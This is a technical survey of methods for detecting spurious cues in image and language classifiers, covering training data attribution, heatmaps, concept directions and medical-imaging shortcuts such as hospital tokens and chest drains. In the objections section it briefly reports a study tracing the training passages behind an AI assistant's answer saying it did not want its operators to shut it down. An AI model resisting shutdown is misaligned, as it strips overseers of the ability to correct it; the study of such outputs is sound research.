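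All of these methods except datamodels need the network's gradients, so attribution involves inspecting the model as well as its data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes attribution in its survey of methods for studying the mechanisms inside neural networks.

### Checking the scores against retraining

A list of influential examples can look convincing and still be wrong. Park and colleagues therefore proposed the *linear datamodeling score*, which compares a method's predictions with actual retraining. The evaluator draws random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training set, trains a model on each, and measures φ. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The final score is the rank correlation between predicted and measured values:

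LDS = ρ( {Σ_{i∈Sⱼ} τᵢ}, {φ(Sⱼ)} ), for j = 1, …, m,

where τᵢ is the score of example i. A value of 1 means that the method puts the subsets in the right order, and 0 means that its order is no better than chance.

To test attribution methods, Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the training set and averaged the results. TRAK did about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. Earlier influence functions and TracIn were much less accurate on the same tests.

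Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data instead. For a small image classifier, MAGIC reached 0.96, while existing methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights that they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the older methods did no better than guessing. The comparison isn't quite even, because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the random seed and predicted how one specific model would turn out, while TRAK is designed to predict the average over seeds. But explaining an unintended cue often requires predictions about a single model. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models learned different rules from the same data, and a method that averages over seeds cannot explain why one of them relied on shared words.

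MAGIC becomes less accurate when more of the training data is removed, for instance 20%, and each new test example requires its own pass back through training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one such pass is enough to predict how removing any subset of the data would affect the model's behavior on that example.

Attribution is now close to exact for small image networks and for fine-tuning a modest language model, as long as the deletions are small. Nobody has checked it by retraining for the pretraining of a large language model, which would require repeating the pretraining many times. Grosse and colleagues validated EK-FAC on networks of up to 810 million weights, but against the narrower nudge described above instead of retraining. In June 2026, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues still called it a fundamental open problem to determine which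 training data most influenced a language model's output (*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*). Their method reverses the usual calculation by adjusting the model towards and away from a text it has generated and measuring how the loss changes on each training example.

A high value on this score also doesn't guarantee that a method will help find cues. A random half of the invented X-rays has about 175 images with drains, and about 160 of those show a collapse, so a drain predicts collapse as well as it does in the full set. Models trained on random subsets would probably all learn the drain rule. A method could therefore predict the small differences between these models very well and still fail to predict what happens when all the drains are removed.

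### A red square that is missing from the test image

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, planted a cue that the usual image explanations cannot show. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, then fine-tuned a standard image network to tell sheep from cows. The test images had no square, and the network often classified sheep as cows.

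They first applied Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the regions that most support a class, to one of these misclassified sheep. The heatmap mostly highlighted the sheep. A heatmap can only assign importance to pixels in the image being tested, and this mistake came from a square that was not in that image. Even if the heatmap had highlighted the bottom right corner, it would only have pointed to the background there.

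Bacha and George then ranked the training images by the cosine similarity between gradients:

S(train, test) = cos( ∇L(train), ∇L(test) ).

The score S is high when a training step on one image would also reduce the loss on the other. The highest-scoring training images were sheep with red squares. A map of how S would change with each pixel of the *training* image showed which part of the image mattered, and it highlighted the square. This combination is called training feature attribution.

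They also checked whether the map changes with the network's reliance on a cue. In a task with dogs, ships and cars, they added a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs and trained a network for each proportion. They then ran a counterfactual test by addition, pasting the patch onto test images of ships. As the proportion rose, accuracy on the patched ships fell because the networks increasingly took them for dogs. A growing share of the most important pixels in the training images also lay inside the patch. The map results come from only five ships per proportion, with ten training images for each ship.

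A separate check kept only the top-ranked 20% of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's mean and trained for one more step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when the kept pixels were chosen at random. With 70% of the pixels kept, there was no clear difference. The maps therefore contain information about which pixels affect a training step, but all the cues in these experiments were conspicuous patches in a fixed corner. If the cue were a slight blur over the whole image, the maps would have no particular region to highlight.

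### Removing the examples that drive a cue

Attribution can also identify training examples to remove. *Better than Balancing* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2023) proposed deleting the examples that contribute most to reliance on a spurious cue, then retraining. Their fuller account, *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024), measures success by *worst-group accuracy*, which is the lowest accuracy in any group when test examples are grouped by label and cue. The drain rule scores zero because it misclassifies every undrained collapse.

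The method uses TRAK to score the effect of each training example on each example in a small validation set. It averages the scores within each group, gives more weight to groups where the model does badly, and deletes the training examples whose combined score is negative.

| Task | Correlated cue | Ordinary training | After deletion | Best method with cue labels for all training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
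| Young or old face | Gender | 56.7% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 45.9% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| Land bird or water bird | Background | 57.9% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 67.2% | 76.0% | 77.7% |

The last column gives the best of three existing methods on each task. Deletion does about as well, even though it needs cue labels only for the validation set. On the age task, it removed about 10,000 images, compared with about 30,000 for balancing the groups. Jain and colleagues retrained the models without the deleted examples, so these results are much stronger evidence than a ranking alone that those examples contributed to the failures.

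It is less clear what was wrong with the images that had the most harmful scores on the age task. Jain and colleagues characterised them using the dataset's existing labels for hair, eyebrows and other features. "Young" people with grey hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows stood out. Many images in the most harmful categories had labelling errors, such as platinum blond hair labelled as grey, so the category names describe these images only roughly. Deleting five such categories entirely raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%.

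The version in the table needs validation examples labelled for the cue, so someone must already know what it is. A second version looks for the cue by comparing the lists of influential training examples for all validation images of a class and separating the images whose lists differ most from the others. Jain and colleagues reached 83.8% on hair colour, 81.0% on birds and 75.0% on MultiNLI using these groups in place of cue labels. The MultiNLI figure is weak evidence that the method can discover cues, because they chose the split by inspection to match the presence of negation. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is a better test because it has no cue labels. There the method separated photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, into those with and without people, and photographs of cauliflower by colour, into cooked and uncooked.

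### Objections and replies

One objection is that the top examples often match the query in wording but not in meaning. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages behind an answer in which an AI assistant said it did not want its operators to shut it down. For the model with 810 million weights, the top 20 passages all shared short strings with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little or nothing to do with its subject. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. Word order also mattered, since a passage had almost no influence unless the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer.

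For the model with 52 billion weights, by contrast, the top passages shared few words with the query but had related themes. One was a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and another was about a man close to death in a desert. So the objection applies mainly to smaller models. Even there, matching wording is not necessarily a mistake in the method, because a small model may learn from repeated phrases. Someone who suspects that a classifier reacts to the word "no" would want to see such matches. Only retraining without the passages could show whether they mattered, and Grosse and colleagues did not attempt it.

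In some highly ranked passages, nearly all the influence came from a few *tokens*, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. These passages often seemed irrelevant, so Grosse and colleagues marked them as spurious and generally left them out of their examples. They did not settle whether the passages were errors or real patterns. Leaving them out matters for anyone looking for cues, because passages like these might well rank highly when a model depends on one odd word.

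Image models have a related problem. When Bacha and George tried ordinary influence functions, the top-ranked images were often outliers, which they did not find helpful as explanations. Earlier work had found that unusual or mislabelled examples tend to rank highly for many different test images because they have large gradients. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing by the size of the gradient, and it gave more readable results. But Park and colleagues found that simple similarity scores are poor predictors of what happens when a model is retrained, so the ranking that is easiest to interpret may be a poor guide to which examples changed the model.

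Influence also tends to be spread across many passages. In a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Single passages rarely had an influence above 0.1, which corresponds to raising the probability of the whole answer by about 10%. A common cue should produce this pattern. If 320 X-rays teach the drain rule, removing one leaves 319 that teach it equally well, so its individual score may be close to zero. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant documents make attribution perform worse for language models too, and gets better results by scoring individual tokens and combining the highest scores.

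The usual reply is to measure *group influence* by adding up the scores of all the examples that might carry the cue. This can reveal a thinly spread effect but misestimate its size. Suppose the model y = θx has 3,000 training points, 2,000 at (1, 1) and 1,000 at (1, 4). Removing one point at (1, 4) shifts θ by about −0.00067, and the influence function estimates this almost exactly. Adding up the estimates for all 1,000 gives −0.67, while the true shift is −1. The error is the same as with three points, despite the extra data, because the group still supplies a third of the curvature. The estimate can be further off for a neural network if deleting the group leads it to learn a different rule. Retraining once without the whole group, as Jain and colleagues did, is the better choice when there is enough compute.

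A group can also be a whole stage of training, such as pretraining or a round of fine-tuning. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a model's behaviour would differ if its developers had skipped the updates from one stage. The researchers used this method to identify stages associated with spurious correlations in image classifiers and a toxic-text detector. The method narrows an investigator's search to particular stages but doesn't identify which property of the data to look for.

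Somebody still has to identify what the influential examples have in common. A red square is easy to notice, but the groups on the age task got their names from labels that the dataset happened to have, and people had to look at the tench photographs to see the difference. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, users without a hint could not identify defective models from the most influential training images, which suggests that many cues would go unnoticed. Training feature attribution helps by narrowing an image down to a region. Concept Influence instead starts from a named property in the model's activations and looks for training examples that promote it, so the investigator must already have a property in mind. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that explanation is the distinctive use of attribution, but a ranked list explains a cue only once someone has put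 the shared property into words. A counterfactual test can then check that explanation.

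## Heatmaps and concept directions in image classifiers

Training data attribution produces a list of training images, whereas a *heatmap*, or saliency map, colours each part of a single input image by how much that part affected the trained network's answer. Computing a heatmap requires the network's weights but none of its training data.

### How to compute a heatmap

An image classifier computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. The backward pass from training can also continue back to the input, where it gives

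∂S/∂xₚ,

the rate at which the class score S changes as pixel p gets brighter. *Gradient saliency* displays the size of this number for every pixel.

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can miss the feature that determined the answer. Suppose a network measures the brightness d of a chest drain on a scale from 0 to 1, and its score for "collapse" is min(1, 2d). When the drain is fully bright, the score is 1, and dimming the drain slightly doesn't change it, so the gradient is zero and the heatmap is blank. *Integrated gradients* solve this by averaging the gradient over a series of images that fade in from a blank one, then multiplying by the total change in each pixel. Here the gradient is 2 for the first half of the series and 0 for the second. The average is 1 and d rises by 1, so the method attributes the whole score to the drain.

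The tests below include two other variants. *SmoothGrad* averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of the image. *Guided backpropagation* sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which produces crisp, detailed pictures.

*Grad-CAM* stops the backward pass at the network's last convolutional layer. The activations there form a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The calculation has four steps:

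1. Find the gradient of the class score for every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over each map Aₖ to get one weight wₖ per map.
3. Add up the maps using these weights and set negative totals to zero: heatmap = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ).
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

If a map for bright lines has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 5 in a cell, and a map for lung texture has a weight of −0.1 and a value of 2 there, Grad-CAM gives the cell a score of 0.8 × 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. The grid often has only 7 by 7 cells, so Grad-CAM marks a region rather than an outline.

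*Layer-wise relevance propagation* divides up the score itself. It starts with the whole score at the output and passes it back layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to what it contributed. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, the relevance of neuron i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ.

For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, the inputs receive relevances of 2 and 1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the class score. In practice, the rule varies somewhat between layers.

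### A source tag on photographs of horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used relevance propagation to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a popular benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local image patterns in several regions of the picture and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a neural network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection and fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision (how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above those without) of 80.5% and 81.6%.

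The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where there was a source tag (a small copyright notice from an online collection of horse pictures). When Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the dataset, they found similar tags at the bottom of about 20% of the horse images.

They then ran counterfactual tests. When they edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's output switched from "car" to "horse". These edits covered only a few pictures, but results across the whole test set were consistent with them. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures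 with a tag than in pictures without one, while the tag made little difference to the neural network.

Comparing groups of pictures can mislead, though, as with the invented X-rays. Both classifiers did better on pictures with show-jumping hurdles, but according to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles as a cue. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees.

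### Grouping heatmaps to review them

Few people would study thousands of heatmaps one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside and few links between them.
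4. Show the groups to a person, who decides whether each one reflects a sensible strategy.

The investigator estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues of the matrix L = D − W, where W has a 1 for each linked pair of heatmaps and D lists how many links each heatmap has. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Four heatmaps that form two linked pairs have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each pair. One extra link between the pairs changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Real groups usually have some links between them, so the investigator looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump.

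SpRAy found four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used to recognize horse pictures: detecting a horse with a rider, a source tag in a portrait-oriented picture, hurdles and other riding equipment, or a source tag in a landscape-oriented picture. A person has to judge only these four strategies.

The tag was visible in one horse picture out of five, so counting tags by label would have exposed the correlation, but only if someone had thought to count them. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that nobody had noticed the tags in almost a decade. They suspect that people who check such pictures look at the horse because they already know what the picture is supposed to show. Automatically sorting the raw images didn't reveal the tag either. Because it covers so few pixels, the images formed a single large group arranged by scene and colour. Even someone who had spotted the tag could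 not have told from the pictures that one classifier relied on it and the other did not.

SpRAy also found a cue that was not in the original dataset. The neural network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. Photographs of aeroplanes often have clear sky at the top and bottom, which the padding turned into uniform blue bands, and the network had learned to treat these bands as evidence of an aeroplane. An earlier manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed this. Filling the padding with random noise lowered the aeroplane score more than any other change, and padding pictures of other objects with plain sky blue raised their aeroplane scores. Someone who examined only the original photographs would have missed the bands, so an inspection of training data has to cover the images as the network receives them.

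*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to ImageNet and to handwritten digits with a planted colour cue. The digit heatmaps split clearly into groups for the models that had learned the cue. SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so a cue that moves around the picture would presumably be harder to find than a source tag or a padded border, which both stay in roughly the same place.

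### What a concept direction is and how to fit one

A heatmap shows which part of an image matters, but not which property of that part. If it highlights the side of the chest on an X-ray, the network may be using the drain, the edge of the lung or both. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which starts from a named property and tests whether it matters to the network's predictions for a whole class. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing whether the concept "woman" matters when a classifier labels a picture as showing a doctor.

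One can treat the m activations at a layer as a point in a space with m dimensions. A *concept direction* is a direction in this space that corresponds to a nameable property, such as stripes. To fit one, the investigator:

1. collects pictures that have the property and a set of random pictures (Kim and colleagues sometimes used as few as 30 examples of a concept)
2. runs all of them through the network and records the activations at the chosen layer
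3. trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.

The linear classifier separates the sets with a flat boundary. The concept direction v is the arrow of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the pictures with the property.

The next step is to measure what happens to a class score when the activations move slightly along v. Write f(x) for the activations of image x and h for the part of the network that turns activations into the score for "zebra". The sensitivity to stripes is

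S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

Any set of pictures produces some direction, even pictures with nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fitting, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if the TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. In widely used image networks, they found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, as expected.

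The score measures only how often S is positive, so a property that raises the class score very slightly in every picture gets the maximum score of 1. The score is therefore a poor measure of how much a network relies on the property.

A more serious difficulty is that v can represent something other than the concept it is named after. Kim and colleagues fitted a direction to pictures of "CEOs" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. Pinstripes ranked highest, probably because of the CEOs' suits. The same could easily happen with the invented X-rays, where most images with drains also show a collapsed lung. A direction fitted to separate those images from a random set could partly represent the disease, and a high score would then not be evidence of an unintended cue. A better comparison would be between collapsed lungs with and without drains. Kim and colleagues allow for this with *relative*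 directions, which they fit between two related sets, such as striped and dotted textures.

### Searching all of ImageNet

TCAV can only test concepts that someone supplies. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) instead found directions in the activations first and then asked a person to name them. They searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for *harmful* spurious features, meaning cues that make a classifier choose a class even when the object is missing. Sparse autoencoders similarly find directions in language models before anyone names them.

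The last layer before the output of their network had 2,048 activations. For each class, they multiplied every activation by its weight in the class score, which shows how much it contributes. They then applied principal component analysis to these contributions over all the training images of the class. This finds the directions in which the images differ most from one another. The class score for an image x becomes a sum with one term per direction:

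score(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + constant.

A group of hummingbird pictures that include a bird feeder may then show up as a direction with a large α. For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, the researchers started from a plain grey image and adjusted it to make α as large as possible. They kept the ten directions whose artificial images the network most confidently assigned to the class. They used a network with extra training to withstand small harmful changes to its input, because this procedure produces only noise with an ordinary network.

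A machine learning researcher labelled each direction after viewing its artificial image, the five training images with the largest α and a Grad-CAM heatmap of each. The researcher marked a direction as spurious if the artificial image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas away from the object. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and yielded 337 spurious directions. A second labeller checked these, which left 322 in 233 classes.

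Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that showed a cue without the object, to confirm that the cue alone was enough to produce the classification. They found these mostly by sorting nine million other images by α. Four networks classified bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, but the networks still classified those images as hummingbirds, even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. A feeder is fully visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%.

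They also built a test set with 75 such photographs for each of 100 cues. The test measures the probability that a network gives a higher class score to a real picture of the class than to a picture of the cue alone, so a network that doesn't use the cues should get close to 1.

| Network | Training data | Score | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network used for the search | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
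| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| BEiT-L | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.921 | 0.927 |

The correction removes the positive part of α for every direction marked as spurious, without retraining. It considerably improved the score of the network used for the search and lowered its ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that those directions carried the cues. The gains for the strongest networks were small.

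Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that spurious features are mainly a problem of the training set, because cues found in one network also caused errors in others. The table only partly supports this, since the first three networks were trained on the same ImageNet classes but their scores range from 0.630 to 0.882. Some of that spread is due to how the researchers chose the photographs. They used only photographs that at least two of four particular networks misclassified, and one of those four was the network used for the search.

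### Planted cues and what users could detect

Nobody knows how many cues ImageNet contains, so a count of 322 gives no detection rate. To measure one, researchers have to plant the cues themselves. Adebayo and colleagues planted three, one at a time: the hospital tag described earlier, a pattern of vertical stripes and a slight blur of the background. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds, and compared models that relied on a cue with normal models that did not.

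They tested TCAV, influence functions and four kinds of heatmap: gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They scored the heatmaps with a standard measure of visual similarity, in which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. For images that contain the cue, the table gives the similarity between a model's heatmap and an ideal map that marks only the cue.

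| Heatmap | Hands, tag: reliant model | Hands, tag: normal model | Dogs, tag: reliant model | Dogs, tag: normal model | Hands, blur: reliant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

The heatmaps of reliant models marked the tag, so someone who already suspects a visible cue can look for it there. But the heatmaps of normal models marked it too. On the dog pictures, the two kinds of model produced nearly indistinguishable heatmaps, and for plain gradients the normal model's heatmap was closer to the ideal map than the reliant model's. Some of this similarity may come from large areas that are dark in both maps, but a bright spot on a tag is still weak evidence of reliance. For the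 blur, none of the heatmaps came close to the ideal map, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

Another measure covers the case where the user doesn't know the cue and looks only at images without it. It compares the heatmaps of a reliant model and a normal model on the same clean images. If the heatmaps look alike, the user gets no warning. For the tag cue in hand X-rays, the similarity was high (0.75) with guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three kinds of heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the four would alert a user. The low figures don't show this by themselves, since they mean that the heatmaps did differ. The conclusion may still be right, because a real user has no normal model for comparison and would have to notice the problem from the reliant model's heatmaps alone.

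TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested them as concepts, and it did not raise false alarms on normal models. It did not detect the blur, even when they tested for it. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of models that relied on the cues did not detectably differ from those of normal models. Similarly, tagged training images ranked at the top of the influence rankings only if the user chose a test image with a tag.

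In their study, explanations did little to change people's minds. The 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For reliant models, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with an explanation but no hint. It reached 2 only for participants who had both a hint and the TCAV scores.

Adebayo and colleagues also tried ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and uses the segments as concepts, so no one has to name the concepts beforehand. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

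### Replies and newer methods

Earlier, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested heatmap methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones or retraining it on shuffled labels. Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, but guided backpropagation still produced plausible pictures that resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Printed letters have sharp edges whether or not the model uses them, which may explain why guided backpropagation was the best of the four at marking a known tag and also the most prone to false alarms.

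*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result of the random-weights test depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a random network's heatmap may trace the object because there is nothing else to trace. The researchers built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, the heatmaps from both ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and looked clearly different from a random network's heatmaps. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. Both papers defend heatmaps against the charge that they ignore the model, but neither addresses whether a person can use heatmaps to find an unsuspected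 cue.

In the searches described above, Lapuschkin and colleagues found the padding and the ImageNet labellers found the bird feeders without being told about them beforehand. Each method compared many images of a class, some of which contained the cue, and showed a person several examples with the same pattern. A user who judges one heatmap at a time has much less evidence. Still, we don't know how often such searches fail, and the cues they found were all visible. The ImageNet labellers were looking for an object that did not belong to the class, so they would probably have missed a blurred background.

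Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) automate more of the search in *Cluster Paths*. They group the activations at several layers and describe each image by the sequence of groups it passes through. To test this, they planted a coloured patch in 90% of their training images, red for cats and blue for dogs. The network scored 96.5% on similar images, but only 54% when the patches had random colours. Of the 4,578 images that followed one of the main paths, 4,576 had a blue patch. Most were dogs, as the planted correlation would produce, but 52 were cats, which would show an investigator that the path follows the patch rather than the animal. However, Kroeger and Bindschaedler knew the cue in advance, and a patch of solid colour is especially easy to see.

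*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses neither the training data nor the model's internals. A language model writes a short description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier returns its probability for the class under study. The language model then repeatedly revises the description to raise that probability. This produces a ranked list of words that strongly activate the class, which may include a background or another cue. Carnemolla and colleagues report that the method is competitive with methods that use a network's weights and activations. They compared them on ImageNet and on two standard tests with known cues (backgrounds in bird pictures and gender in hair-colour pictures).

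This weakens the case that listing candidate cues requires access to a model's internals, at least for cues that a short description can express and an image generator can draw. A hospital's particular tag or a band of repeated border pixels would be much harder to find this way. The generated pictures may also show the class object along with the cue, so an investigator would still have to test the cue by itself, as Neuhaus and colleagues did with empty bird feeders. The blinded test with users was not repeated for either of the newer methods, and no method described here has reliably found the background blur.

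## Medical images: hospital marks, chest drains and skin markings

Medical images contain traces of the hospital that made them and of the treatment the patient has already had. Both often correlate with disease, so a network can score well without learning much about the disease.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They tested each network on new images from the two hospitals and from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The table gives the *AUC*, the probability that a network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

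| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both, pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' images had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images, but within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained there alone. The pooled score was higher because pneumonia was much more common at one hospital, appearing in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the pool came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. The AUC is the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia image and one other image, in which the pneumonia image gets the higher score. A rule that uses only the hospital, and scores every Mount Sinai image higher, ranks 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of these pairs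 correctly. In about another 25%, both images come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half right, so the AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

A network can follow the rule only if it can recognise the hospital. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark left and right. Other parts of the image also identified the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the heatmap's 49 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

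These heatmaps describe the network that identified hospitals, so they show only that the pneumonia network could have used the cue. Changing the training data gave better evidence. Zech and colleagues built training sets with equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise and the fall there could be due to chance. The gap between the pooled images and Indiana is clearer evidence, because it was statistically significant when the cases were divided unevenly (p < 0.001) but not when they were divided evenly (p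 = 0.88).

Counting pneumonia cases by hospital would have raised the suspicion before anyone trained a network. Heatmaps alone would have highlighted the tokens without showing why they were useful. Other cues were neither listed in the records nor flagged by the researchers. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients without error. When Zech and colleagues looked through the images afterwards, they found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the system stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours.

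### Collapsed lungs with and without drains

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on the NIH collection and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. A radiologist then relabelled every collapsed lung in the test set as drained or undrained. Of these, 80% had a drain, the same share as in the invented collection. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapses with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, because an untreated collapse can kill.

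This is a stratified evaluation, so the gap might exist because undrained collapses are harder to see. The same paper describes a hip fracture network that found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, a gap that subtlety alone could explain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence on drains. Its classifiers gave higher collapse scores to images with drains even among patients without collapsed lungs, where the size of the collapse can't be the reason. Some of these patients may still have shown signs of a recent collapse, so only editing the drain out of the images would settle whether the classifiers respond to the drain itself.

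Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the two groups from the network's activations, without the drain labels. They clustered all the test images of collapsed lungs by their activations just before the output, then looked for clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. Someone who looked through both clusters would probably have noticed the difference. The same procedure failed to separate limb X-rays with metal implants from those without. Implants appeared in 29% of the images in one cluster and 26% of those in the other.

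Both kinds of inspection led to the same cue on this one network. Relabelling measured the problem precisely but required a radiologist who already suspected drains. Clustering could be done without suspecting a particular cue, but it split the images into two groups without identifying what distinguished them, and it produced nothing useful on the limb images.

### COVID-19 and the source of the images

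Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated this arrangement with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Anyone who reads a description of the dataset can see the risk, because any systematic difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly. But they can't tell from the description which differences a network will use.

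The networks lost half their predictive performance on a second dataset, from the region of Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region. Simpler networks had the same problem. It also persisted when the researchers counted only patients whose radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a mismatch between the labels of the two datasets does not explain it.

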